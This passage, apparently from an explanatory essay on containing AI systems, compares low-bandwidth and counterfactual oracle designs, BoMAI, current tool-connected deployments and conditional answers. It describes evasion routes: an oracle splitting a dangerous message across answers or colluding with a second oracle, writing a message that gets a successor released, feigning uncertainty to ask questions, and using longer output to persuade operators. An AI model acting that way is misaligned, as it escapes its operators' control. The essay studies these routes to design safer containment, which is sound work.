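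The low-bandwidth oracle is instead restricted to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. The laboratory could give it 32 candidate alloys and ask which would perform best in a test, so its answer would carry five bits. If *r* is the chosen alloy's rank in the test, the reward could be (32 − *r*)/31, which is 1 for the best alloy and 0 for the worst. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might spread a dangerous message across several answers that are each harmless alone.

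Two such oracles could do the same together. Suppose the operators think any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the operators can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and check one at a time.

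Both designs show that an oracle can be useful without making its own queries, but it can still learn about people from the operators' questions. From the list of 32 alloys, for example, it can learn what the laboratory can make and is willing to consider. The designs differ more in their feedback. The counterfactual oracle's reward never depends on how a reader reacted, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle receives its reward after people have acted on its answer, so it can learn how they respond. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest using the low-bandwidth oracle for questions where people will recognise a good result only when they see it, which works only if the oracle knows a lot about them.

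The counterfactual oracle is therefore closer to the purpose of the ban. But like BoMAI, which may talk freely to an operator sealed in with it, it depends on the system caring about the reward its builders chose. Armstrong and O'Rourke make pessimistic assumptions about how clever the oracle might be, but they assume that it wants rewards. An untrusted system with other goals could still write the message that got a successor released. The short list would limit such a system too, as long as no combination of the listed answers was dangerous.

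### What developers do now

Most developers in 2026 are moving away from anything like a strict box. They connect their systems to search engines, databases and other programs, and often encourage them to ask users about unclear requests. Each search or clarifying question is a query. Even some test environments that developers meant to isolate failed to contain their systems that year.

To ask useful clarifying questions, a system has to recognise what it doesn't know. *KnowRL* (2025) describes language models as persistently inconsistent in judging the limits of their knowledge, and tries to improve this through training. The model proposes tasks that it rates as within or beyond its ability, and is rewarded for rating them consistently. Better self-knowledge would lead an honest system to ask fewer pointless questions, but it would not stop a hostile one from pretending to be unsure so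 that it could ask.

A boxed system can sometimes replace a clarifying question with a conditional answer. If the laboratory forgot to say how fitters tighten the bolts, the system could supply one recipe for hand tightening and another for a power tool. Three unanswered yes-or-no questions would require up to eight recipes, and ten would require up to 1,024. The operators would have to read more, which gives a hostile system more room to persuade them, and they would have to avoid telling it which recipe they used. With only one or two missing facts, the burden on the laboratory would be very small.
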